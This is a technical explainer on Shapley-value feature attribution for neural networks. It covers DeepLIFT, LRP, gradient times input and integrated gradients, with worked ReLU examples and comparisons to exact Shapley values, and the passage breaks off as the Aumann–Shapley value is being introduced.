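# DeepSHAP and gradient-based approximations of Shapley values in neural networks

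## Shapley values for a network's inputs

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s, and machine-learning researchers later used it to divide a single prediction among a model's input features. Computing exact Shapley values for a neural network takes a number of evaluations that doubles with each added feature. DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and related methods instead use one or more backward passes through the network, which is much faster but usually introduces some error.

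Suppose a network estimates the risk of default on a loan from an applicant's income, age and existing debt. It estimates 30 percent for one applicant and 10 percent for another, chosen for comparison. An *attribution* is the number a method gives to each feature as its share of one prediction. Here the attributions might be +25 points for debt, −8 for income and +3 for age, which add up to the 20-point difference between the two estimates. The comparison applicant is the *reference input* (many papers write "baseline"). Its values stand in for the features that the method treats as absent.

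If the network were a weighted sum of its inputs, each feature's share would be its weight times the difference between its actual value and its reference value, regardless of the other features. When features interact, a feature's share can depend on the order in which the features are switched from their reference values to their actual ones. For example, if high debt raises the estimate only when income is low, the share of debt depends on whether income has already been switched. No order is more justified than any other, so the Shapley value averages the feature's share over all of them.

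### The formula

Number the features 1 to $n$, write $N$ for the full set, and call any subset $S$ of them a coalition. A *value function* $v$ is the rule that says what the model outputs when only the features in $S$ are present. In the ordering form, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orderings of the features and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that ordering. Many orderings put the same set in front of $i$. Grouping them gives the coalition form:

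$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which the members of $S$, and no other features, come before $i$. With three features, a feature's contribution has weight 1/3 when it enters first, 1/6 when it enters second after a given one of the other two, and 1/3 when it enters last.

Shapley values have four properties, and no other rule for dividing the gain has all of them:

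- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, which is the output minus the reference output when a single reference input stands in for absent features.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.

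### Two functions small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each *layer* computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Function A is a single ReLU unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, with the input (2, 1). Function B nests one ReLU inside another, $\mathrm{relu}(2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)-x_2)$, with the input (3, 2). Both have the reference input (0, 0). Two features form four coalitions, so four evaluations of each function are enough to compute its exact Shapley values.

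| Features present | Input to A | Output of A | Input to B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (2, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 | (3, 2) | 2 |

In function A, $x_1$ adds 1 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The other feature adds 0 if it enters first, because by itself it only just reaches the threshold, and 1 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The two values sum to 2, as efficiency requires.

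In function B, $x_2$ can only lower the output. $x_1$ adds 4 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. $x_2$ changes nothing if it enters first, because the outer ReLU keeps the output at zero, and it subtracts 2 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is −1. The attributions (3, −1) again sum to 2.

### Three meanings of "absent"

A network needs a number for every input, so evaluating it without some features requires choosing numbers to replace them. The game-theoretic formula doesn't specify how. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the Shapley value is unique only once the value function is fixed, and that different papers had chosen different value functions. Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the input being explained, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. Three choices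 of value function matter for what follows.

The *baseline* value function fills the empty slots from one reference input $x'$: $v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{\bar S})$. Functions A and B use it.

The *marginal* value function fills in the features outside $S$ from many reference inputs and averages the outputs: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})]$, with $z$ drawn from a *background distribution*, often a sample of the training data. Many papers call the result interventional. Because the average can be moved outside the Shapley formula, a marginal Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values over the background distribution, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves.

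The *conditional* value function also averages the network's output, but only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the present features: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$. The distribution of the absent features in this average can therefore depend on the values of the present ones.

For function A, the choice changes the Shapley values. Let the background distribution consist of two equally likely inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 1). The baseline Shapley values with reference (0, 0) are (1.5, 0.5), as before. With reference (2, 1), adding a feature changes nothing, so they are (0, 0). The marginal Shapley values are the average of these two results, (0.75, 0.25). For the conditional version, knowing either feature is enough to identify the input as (2, 1), so each one-member coalition already has the value 2, up from an average output of 1, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). The marginal and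 conditional values each sum to 1 rather than 2 because they compare the output with its average over the background distribution.

When the features are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional versions coincide, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. Otherwise they can differ greatly. One of their examples is a function that squares its second input and ignores the first. Nearly all the data lie at (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal parts, with a very rare point at (5, 5). At that rare point, the conditional Shapley values give each feature 11.25. The first feature gets a share because its value reveals the value of the second. The same problem occurred with a real dataset. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but the conditional method still gave them non-zero attributions.

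Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommend marginal values for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply, with risk management in mind, that marginal values require evaluating the model at combinations of features that never occur, and that strongly correlated features can then receive implausibly large attributions. Both objections are reasonable. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) say the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal values show which inputs the model's function uses, while conditional values can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with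 it.

Some confusion comes from the SHAP framework, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined it with conditional expectations but, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes, approximated these in practice with marginal ones, which ignore the dependence between present and absent features. The practical situation is simpler for neural networks, because in their 2022 survey Chen and colleagues knew of no method built specifically for deep networks that estimates conditional Shapley values. The network-specific methods in the survey aim to estimate the baseline or the marginal version.

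Another drawback of the baseline version is that someone must choose the reference input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one input encodes gender. If the code for male is 0 and the reference input is all zeros, being male gets an attribution of 0. Recoding male as 1 and adjusting the model to keep every prediction the same changes the attribution to −10, because zero no longer means male.

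### The cost of an exact answer

There are $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. For functions A and B, that means four evaluations. The number rises to about a million for 20 features, about a billion for 30, and roughly $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. With a background distribution of 100 inputs, each coalition needs 100 evaluations instead of one.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in general unless some long-standing beliefs in complexity theory are false. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved hardness results even for the baseline version, the simplest of the three. One of their proofs constructs a network of sigmoid units (a smooth, S-shaped alternative to the ReLU) that simulates a weighted vote. Deciding whether a given voter can ever change the outcome of such a vote is a known hard problem,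 and computing the Shapley value of the corresponding input would answer this question. For linear models and single decision trees, however, baseline and marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

Exact Shapley values can still be computed for some networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves bounds on a network's output over whole regions of inputs. Its algorithm splits the coalitions into groups and bounds the network's output over each group. It stops splitting a group once the upper and lower bounds meet. On tabular data with 100 background inputs, plain enumeration ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU beyond $2^{20}$ coalitions. The new algorithm computed exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, with a median run time of about five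 minutes at that size, and useful bounds for up to $2^{60}$.

The algorithm also solved one image case with 64 blocks of pixels exactly in 34 seconds. It could do this because the network's output happened to be constant across very many coalitions, which let the algorithm process them in groups rather than one at a time. On three other datasets, each with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight bounds. Exact values can now be computed for some networks with a few dozen features, but one cannot tell which networks from the number of features alone.

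### Sampling, bias and variance

The usual alternative to enumeration is to sample orderings at random and average over them. For each ordering, one starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records the change in output at each step. This takes $n+1$ evaluations of the value function per ordering and yields a contribution for every feature (*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, 2021).

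In function A, one random ordering gives $x_1$ either 1 or 2, each with probability one half, and the average over many orderings approaches the correct value of 1.5. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, from 0.5 after one to 0.05 after a hundred. Each additional correct decimal place therefore requires a hundred times as many orderings. For the 784-pixel image, explaining one prediction with a thousand orderings and a single reference input takes 785,000 evaluations.

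The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias. *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average, and more sampling removes it. *Bias* is the gap between that average and the true value, which remains however many samples are used. Sampling random orderings gives an unbiased estimate, so a long enough run can serve as a reference for testing faster methods when enumeration is infeasible.

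A deterministic method can have bias but no variance. Suppose a method returned (1, 1) for function A every time. Its bias would be −0.5 for the first feature and +0.5 for the second, and running it again would not reduce the error. It would still satisfy efficiency, because (1, 1) sums to 2, as (1.5, 0.5) does. Efficiency constrains only the total, so a method can satisfy it exactly and still divide the credit wrongly. Chen and colleagues classify DeepSHAP and its predecessor, DeepLIFT, as biased methods with no variance.

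### Why a network invites a shortcut

Sampling uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would work just as well for a decision tree. A neural network also has an internal structure that can be used. It is a composition of simple steps, most of which are weighted sums, for which the Shapley values are trivial. Only the nonlinear steps are difficult, and each ReLU is a function of a single number with one bend in it. A natural approach is to divide the credit at each step and pass the shares back from the output to the inputs.

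The *gradient* is the list of the output's rates of change with respect to each input. Training depends on gradients, so every deep-learning library computes them efficiently. One backward pass gives the rates of change for all the inputs. It takes only a few times as much computation as one evaluation, however many inputs there are, and far less than 785,000 evaluations.

A gradient describes a function only near one point, while Shapley values depend on outputs at points far apart. Function A has the gradient (1, 1) at the input (2, 1) and (0, 0) at the reference input (0, 0), where the ReLU is off. The bend that makes the Shapley values 1.5 and 0.5 lies somewhere between the two points, and neither gradient is enough to locate it. To approximate Shapley values closely, a backward pass must use information about the reference input as well as the input itself.

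## Gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT (2015–2017)

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers developed several attribution methods that need only one backward pass to explain why a network classified an image or a stretch of DNA as it did. Most were not designed to estimate Shapley values, but DeepSHAP later reused much of their machinery and inherited some of the errors that functions A and B reveal.

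The simplest of these methods is *gradient times input*. It multiplies each feature's value by the output's rate of change with respect to that feature:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret this product through a first-order Taylor expansion, as an estimate of the change in output when every feature becomes zero. The method extrapolates along the tangent at $x$ to the origin, so zero serves as the reference input, although it never evaluates the network there.

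Function A, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, has gradient (1, 1) at the input (2, 1), so gradient times input gives attributions of (2, 1). They sum to 3, but the output rises by only 2 from its value at the origin. The attributions overshoot by 1 because the tangent falls to −1 at the origin, where the function is 0. In function B, $\mathrm{relu}(2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)-x_2)$, both ReLUs are active at (3, 2). The function is locally $2x_1-2-x_2$, with gradient (2, −1), so the attributions are (6, −2), which sum to 4 instead of 2. Efficiency fails in both cases, and the attribution to $x_1$ in function B is twice its Shapley value of 3.

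### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a route that makes no mention of gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a stock of "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer, each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that feed it. Suppose neuron $j$ computes $z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j$ before its nonlinearity, where $a_i$ are the outputs of the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ the weights, and $b_j$ the *bias*, a constant such as the −1 in function A. The epsilon rule is

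$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

Each input's share is proportional to what it added to the weighted sum. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

With $\varepsilon=0$, function A has an output relevance of 2. The two features and the bias contribute 2, 1 and −1 to a sum of 2, so each receives relevance equal to its contribution. In function B, the outer ReLU passes 4 to the inner one and −2 to $x_2$. $x_1$ contributes 3 to the inner ReLU's sum of $3-1=2$, so it receives $\tfrac{3}{2}\times4=6$. Gradient times input gave the same values.

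The agreement holds for every ReLU network. If a ReLU is on, its output $a_j$ equals its sum $z_j$. Take a hidden layer that feeds the output neuron $k$ directly, and start with $R_k=z_k$. The hidden neuron $j$ then receives $R_j=a_jw_{jk}$. One layer further down, the rule divides by $z_j$, which cancels the factor $a_j$:

$$R_i=\sum_{j\ \text{on}}\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_jw_{jk}=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{on}}w_{ij}w_{jk}.$$

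The last sum is the gradient of the output with respect to $a_i$. A ReLU that is off outputs zero and passes nothing back, just as its gradient is zero. The same cancellation repeats at every layer. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, and in their 2017 paper they also credit *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) with the result.

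A non-zero $\varepsilon$ breaks the equality. An active ReLU then multiplies the signal by $z_j/(z_j+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ a neuron whose sum is 0.1 passes on only half the signal. Papers disagree about whether this helps. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) favors the epsilon rule because plain gradient times input is noisy in deep networks, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 to get smoother attributions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) argues that the value is rather arbitrary and can itself add noise or damp the explanation. The damping has no obvious advantage for approximating Shapley values, because nothing in the Shapley formula corresponds to weakening signals more when a neuron's sum is smaller.

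LRP is a family of rules that includes the epsilon rule. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) shows that several of these rules work by replacing the ordinary gradient on each edge of the network with a modified one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the computation graph that deep-learning libraries already build for gradients. Transformers need further rules for attention, which this report covers later with the software.

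### A reference that no input produces

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote the epsilon rule in a form that exposes its hidden reference. Let $\sigma$ be the nonlinearity. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the derivative $\sigma'(z)$ at each neuron. LRP multiplies by $\sigma(z)/z$ instead, which is the same as

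$$\frac{\sigma(z)-0}{z-0}.$$

This is the average slope between zero and $z$ if $\sigma(0)=0$. LRP thus behaves as if every neuron's reference value were zero, and the final multiplication by $x_i$ sets the reference value of each input feature to zero as well.

In a network with biases, those two requirements contradict each other. If both features of function A are zero, the sum inside the ReLU is −1. The sum is zero only when $x_1+x_2=1$, which requires at least one nonzero feature. LRP compares the input (2, 1) with a state the network can't be in, so there is no reference output that its attributions could add up to. Shrikumar and colleagues noted in 2016 that all the reference activations are zero when the biases and the reference input are zero, but that biases are often nonzero in practice.

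Removing the biases makes LRP's attributions sum to the output, but they can still differ from the Shapley values. Without its bias, function B becomes $\mathrm{relu}(2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)-x_2)$, whose output at (3, 2) is 4. LRP still gives (6, −2), which now sums to 4. The exact Shapley values are (5, −1), because $x_2$ lowers the output by 2 when it is added after $x_1$ and by nothing when it is added before.

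The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so $\sigma(z)/z$ grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero. At $z=0.01$ the ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful attributions for sigmoid networks.

### Saturation and sudden jumps

A gradient at the input can also miss a feature entirely. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a network that computes $1-\mathrm{relu}(1-i_1-i_2)$. Its output is 0 at (0, 0) and reaches 1 once the inputs add up to 1. At (1, 1) the output is *saturated*. A small change in either input doesn't affect it, so the gradient is zero. Setting one input to zero doesn't affect it either, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal therefore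 both attribute 0 to each input, leaving the rise from 0 to 1 unexplained. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each input, since whichever is added first produces the whole rise.

Gradient times input can also jump where the function is continuous, because the gradient itself jumps. For a single ReLU with a bias of −10, the output and gradient are both zero just below $x=10$. At $x=10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and implicitly −10 to the bias.

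Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to address both problems. It runs the network once on the input and once on an actual reference input, recording every neuron's activation each time. The backward pass then uses the differences between the two sets of activations.

### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

Write $\Delta t$ for a neuron's value on the input minus its value on the reference input. DeepLIFT assigns contributions $C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}$ that must satisfy

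$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t,$$

which the authors call summation-to-delta and which is efficiency under another name. A *multiplier* is a contribution divided by the input change that produced it:

$$m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a partial derivative, except that the change is finite. Multipliers combine through a chain rule of the familiar form. If the features $x_i$ feed hidden neurons $y_j$, which feed the output $t$, then

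$$m_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\sum_j m_{\Delta y_j\Delta t}\,m_{\Delta x_i\Delta y_j}.$$

DeepLIFT adopts this rule as a definition. The rule guarantees that the attributions still sum to the change in output, so one backward pass is enough to compute them.

What remains is to choose a multiplier for each kind of step. For a weighted sum $z=b+\sum_iw_ia_i$, the *Linear rule* uses the weight $w_i$. The bias drops out because it is the same in both runs. The 2017 version also sorts the terms into rises and falls:

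$$\Delta z^+=\sum_{i:\,w_i\Delta a_i>0}w_i\Delta a_i,\qquad \Delta z^-=\sum_{i:\,w_i\Delta a_i<0}w_i\Delta a_i.$$

When a neuron's positive and negative changes cancel, so that $\Delta a_i=0$, the rule gives half the weight to each side so that credit still passes back through both parts.

For a nonlinearity $y=\sigma(z)$, the *Rescale rule* ignores the sorting and uses a single finite slope:

$$m_{\Delta z\Delta y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}=\frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(z^0)}{z-z^0},$$

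where $z^0$ is the neuron's sum on the reference input. When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, the ordinary derivative takes its place. LRP's slope has the same form with $z^0$ fixed at zero, and so LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference agree when there are no biases and $\sigma(0)=0$, as Ancona and colleagues proved.

On the saturated network, the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the slope is 1/2. Each input changes the sum by −1 and the final subtraction flips the sign, so each input gets 0.5, its exact Shapley value. Rescale also removes the jump. With a reference of zero, it gives $x$ an attribution of 0.01 at $x=10.01$.

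In function A, the sum goes from −1 at the reference to 2 at the input, a change of 3, while the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 2. The only multiplier needed is therefore the slope 2/3, and the attributions are $2\times\tfrac23=\tfrac43$ and $1\times\tfrac23=\tfrac23$. They add up to 2, as they should, but the Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2.

Rescale splits the credit two to one because $x_1$ raised the sum twice as much as $x_2$. It cannot account for the fact that $x_1$ alone crosses the threshold, while $x_2$ alone leaves the output unchanged.

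Function B needs two slopes:

- The inner sum goes from −1 to 2 and the inner ReLU from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3.
- The outer sum goes from 0 to $2\times2-2=2$ and the outer ReLU also from 0 to 2, so its slope is 1.
- Passing back along the weights, $x_1$ gets $3\times\tfrac23\times2\times1=4$, and $x_2$ gets $2\times(-1)\times1=-2$.

The Shapley values are (3, −1), so each attribution is too large by 1 in absolute value. Rescale assigns $x_2$ the full decrease of 2 in the output, as if $x_1$ were always present before it. But $x_2$ doesn't lower the output when it enters first.

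Networks that multiply two neurons together, as the gates in many recurrent networks do, need a separate rule for the product. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$. At (3, 2), with a reference of zero, using ordinary gradients for the product yields attributions of (4, 4), which add up to twice the output of 4. Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that each factor's multiplier should be the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. This gives (2, 2), which are the exact Shapley values here.

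### RevealCancel

Lundberg and Lee pointed out in 2016, when only the Linear and Rescale rules were available, that DeepLIFT can serve as a fast approximation of baseline Shapley values. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule, *RevealCancel*, which they explicitly presented as a better approximation.

The motivating example is the minimum of two inputs, which a network can compute as $i_1-\mathrm{relu}(i_1-i_2)$. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the output is 1. Under Rescale, the ReLU has a slope of 1, so $i_1$ gets $3-3=0$ and $i_2$ gets 1. The smaller input gets all the credit, even though setting either input to 0 would make the minimum 0.

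RevealCancel treats the total rise $\Delta z^+$ and the total fall $\Delta z^-$ at a nonlinearity as two players, and averages over the two orders in which they can arrive:

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^+)-\sigma(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^-=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^-)-\sigma(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^+)\big].$$

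The rises and the falls then have separate multipliers, $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$. The numerators are exact Shapley values for a two-player game at one neuron. For the minimum of two inputs, the rule correctly gives each input half the output.

At the outer ReLU of function B, the reference sum is 0, the rise is 4 and the fall is −2. The rise adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so the average is $\Delta y^+=3$. The fall subtracts 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so $\Delta y^-=-1$. The multipliers are therefore 3/4 for the rise and 1/2 for the fall. Propagating them back to the inputs gives $x_1$ a contribution of $3\times\tfrac23\times2\times\tfrac34=3$ and $x_2$ a contribution of $-2\times\tfrac12=-1$, which match the Shapley values.

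RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale for function A. Both features increase the sum, so the rise is 3 and the fall is 0. With only one player, there is no order to average over, so RevealCancel uses Rescale's slope of 2/3. Within the group of rises (or falls), features still share the group's attribution in proportion to their size. Later work on background distributions introduced another reading of both rules, as ways of grouping features into coalitions.

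| Method | Slope used at each ReLU | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ | (2, 1) | (6, −2) |
| LRP, $\varepsilon=0$ | $\sigma(z)/z$ | (2, 1) | (6, −2) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $\Delta y/\Delta z$ | (4/3, 2/3) | (4, −2) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | separate slopes for rises and falls | (4/3, 2/3) | (3, −1) |
| Exact Shapley values | | (3/2, 1/2) | (3, −1) |

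Shrikumar and colleagues did not recommend RevealCancel everywhere. They preferred Rescale when a neuron stays below its threshold because its inputs are noise, since Rescale then passes back no credit. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2-1)$ is 0 both at (2, 2) and at a reference of zero. Rescale gives (0, 0), while RevealCancel gives (0.5, −0.5), because $x_1$ would have turned the neuron on if $x_2$ had stayed at its reference. The Shapley values are also (0.5, −0.5), so a Shapley estimator needs to keep the credit that Shrikumar and colleagues wanted to suppress as noise.

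The DeepLIFT experiments showed that the attributions were useful for particular tasks, but didn't measure how close they were to Shapley values. One experiment used the attributions to choose up to 157 pixels (a fifth of the image) whose removal should turn one handwritten digit into another, then measured how far the network's log-odds moved. RevealCancel did best, and substituting Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Another experiment used simulated DNA, where one task was to detect whether two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, were both present. Gradient times input and Rescale sometimes missed the relevance of TAL1. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this, while keeping Rescale on the convolutional layers reduced noise.

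RevealCancel was also rarely implemented outside the original DeepLIFT code. According to the FAQ for Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the later implementations in DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum all lack it because it is hard to write as a simple replacement for a library's gradient function. Rescale is easy to write that way, so most people who run "DeepLIFT" today are using Rescale.

### Why all of them are exact for linear models

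In a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_iw_ix_i$, each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-x_i')$. If the reference $x'$ is zero, this is $w_ix_i$.

Each method gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_ix_i$. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient, $w_i$, by $x_i$. DeepLIFT's Linear rule multiplies $w_i$ by $\Delta x_i=x_i$. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) states this result as its first proposition, for these two methods, integrated gradients and *occlusion* (replacing one feature at a time and recording the drop in the output). LRP with $\varepsilon=0$ also gives $w_ix_i$, because it starts with the relevance $f(x)$ and assigns feature $i$ the fraction $w_ix_i/f(x)$ of it.

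Gradient times input and LRP implicitly fix the reference at zero, so their attributions can differ from the Shapley values for any other reference. For $f(x)=2x$ with $x=5$ and a reference of 3, the Shapley value is 4. DeepLIFT also gives 4, but gradient times input and LRP give 10.

The proposition also applies to a ReLU network if none of its ReLUs switches between on and off across all the coalitions. The network then acts as one linear function on every input used in the Shapley formula, so the methods are exact. All the error on functions A and B comes from ReLUs that switch. The methods' accuracy on a trained network therefore depends partly on how far the reference is from the input, because more ReLUs can switch over a longer distance.

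### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected that DeepLIFT and LRP lack *implementation invariance*, a criticism that has persisted. A method has this property if it gives identical attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even when their weights and layers differ. They argue that attribution methods should have it because attributions divide credit for the output among the inputs. Without it, two training runs that arrive at the same function with different weights could produce different explanations.

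Their counterexample is a pair of networks:

$$f=\mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the inner ReLU. The order changes the intermediate value only when $x_1<1$, and then the outer ReLU outputs zero in both networks, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both output 1.

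For $f$, the inner slopes are 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1/2, and Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5). For $g$, the first inner ReLU has slope 2/3 and the outer one has slope 1, so Rescale gives (2, −1). The Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because they depend only on outputs, so Rescale matches them exactly for $f$ but not for $g$.

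The objection matters for estimating Shapley values even if one doesn't accept invariance as a principle. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same Shapley values, and a method that gives them different answers must be wrong for at least one. An invariant method can still be wrong for both. Gradient times input is invariant because the gradient depends only on the function, but it gives (3, −1) for both networks, and these are not the Shapley values.

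Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also fails on this pair, but that depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. If it doesn't, LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), like Rescale. If it does, as in the epsilon rule above, LRP equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) both times. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim against both methods without this qualification.

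RevealCancel happens to pass the test, giving (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it isn't invariant in general. For example, function A's network can gain two hidden neurons that each compute $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$, one feeding the outer ReLU with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. They cancel for every input, so the function is unchanged. But the change in the outer ReLU's input now consists of a rise of 5 and a fall of 2 instead of a rise of 3, and RevealCancel's attributions move from (1.33, 0.67) to (1.4, 0.6).

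Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which doesn't hold in general for finite differences. It does hold for a chain of steps with one input each, because the intermediate differences cancel. But when several inputs meet at a nonlinearity, the propagation rule has to split the change among them, and the split depends on where the network's designer or the training process put the nonlinearities.

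Shrikumar and colleagues have other reasons for using finite differences. They want an attribution to reflect how the output behaves over a range of inputs. Finite differences can be nonzero where the gradient is zero, they vary continuously, and they never assign credit to a bias. They also take little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, satisfies invariance by averaging gradients along a path from the reference to the input, which takes 20 to 300 evaluations. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale usually comes close to integrated gradients in a single pass, especially on simple models. For the minimum of two inputs, both methods give all the credit to the smaller one. Sundararajan and colleagues knew that Shapley values would split the credit equally and thought the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

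## Integrated gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value (1974 and 2017)

In their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Their formula, now called the Aumann–Shapley value, became a standard way to divide shared costs. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to neural networks as integrated gradients, which divides a network's output among its inputs.

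### Sharing the cost of water

Suppose a water company gets one unit of water free from a spring and pays 1 for each additional unit. A town uses 2 units and a farm uses 1, so the company pays 2. If the town uses $x_1$ units and the farm uses $x_2$, the cost is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, which is function A.

If the players are the town and the farm, their Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The farm pays little because its water would cost nothing if the town used none.

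Aumann and Shapley's approach treats every drop of water as a player, and the drops arrive in random order. The first third of the water is free, and the rest costs 1 per unit. Each drop is equally likely to arrive at any point in the order, whoever uses it, so the average cost is 2/3 per unit for both users. The town pays 4/3 and the farm pays 2/3. The farm's water would cost nothing if the farm were the only user, but this no longer affects its share, because the farm's drops almost never all arrive before the town's.

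The same reasoning works for any smooth cost function $C(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. When a proportion $t$ of all the drops has arrived, the law of large numbers implies that almost exactly a proportion $t$ of each customer's drops is among them. The amounts supplied so far are therefore $(tx_1,\dots,tx_n)$, and the next drop for customer $i$ adds the marginal cost $\partial C/\partial x_i$ at that point. Averaging over $t$ and adding up all of customer $i$'s drops gives the *Aumann–Shapley value*:

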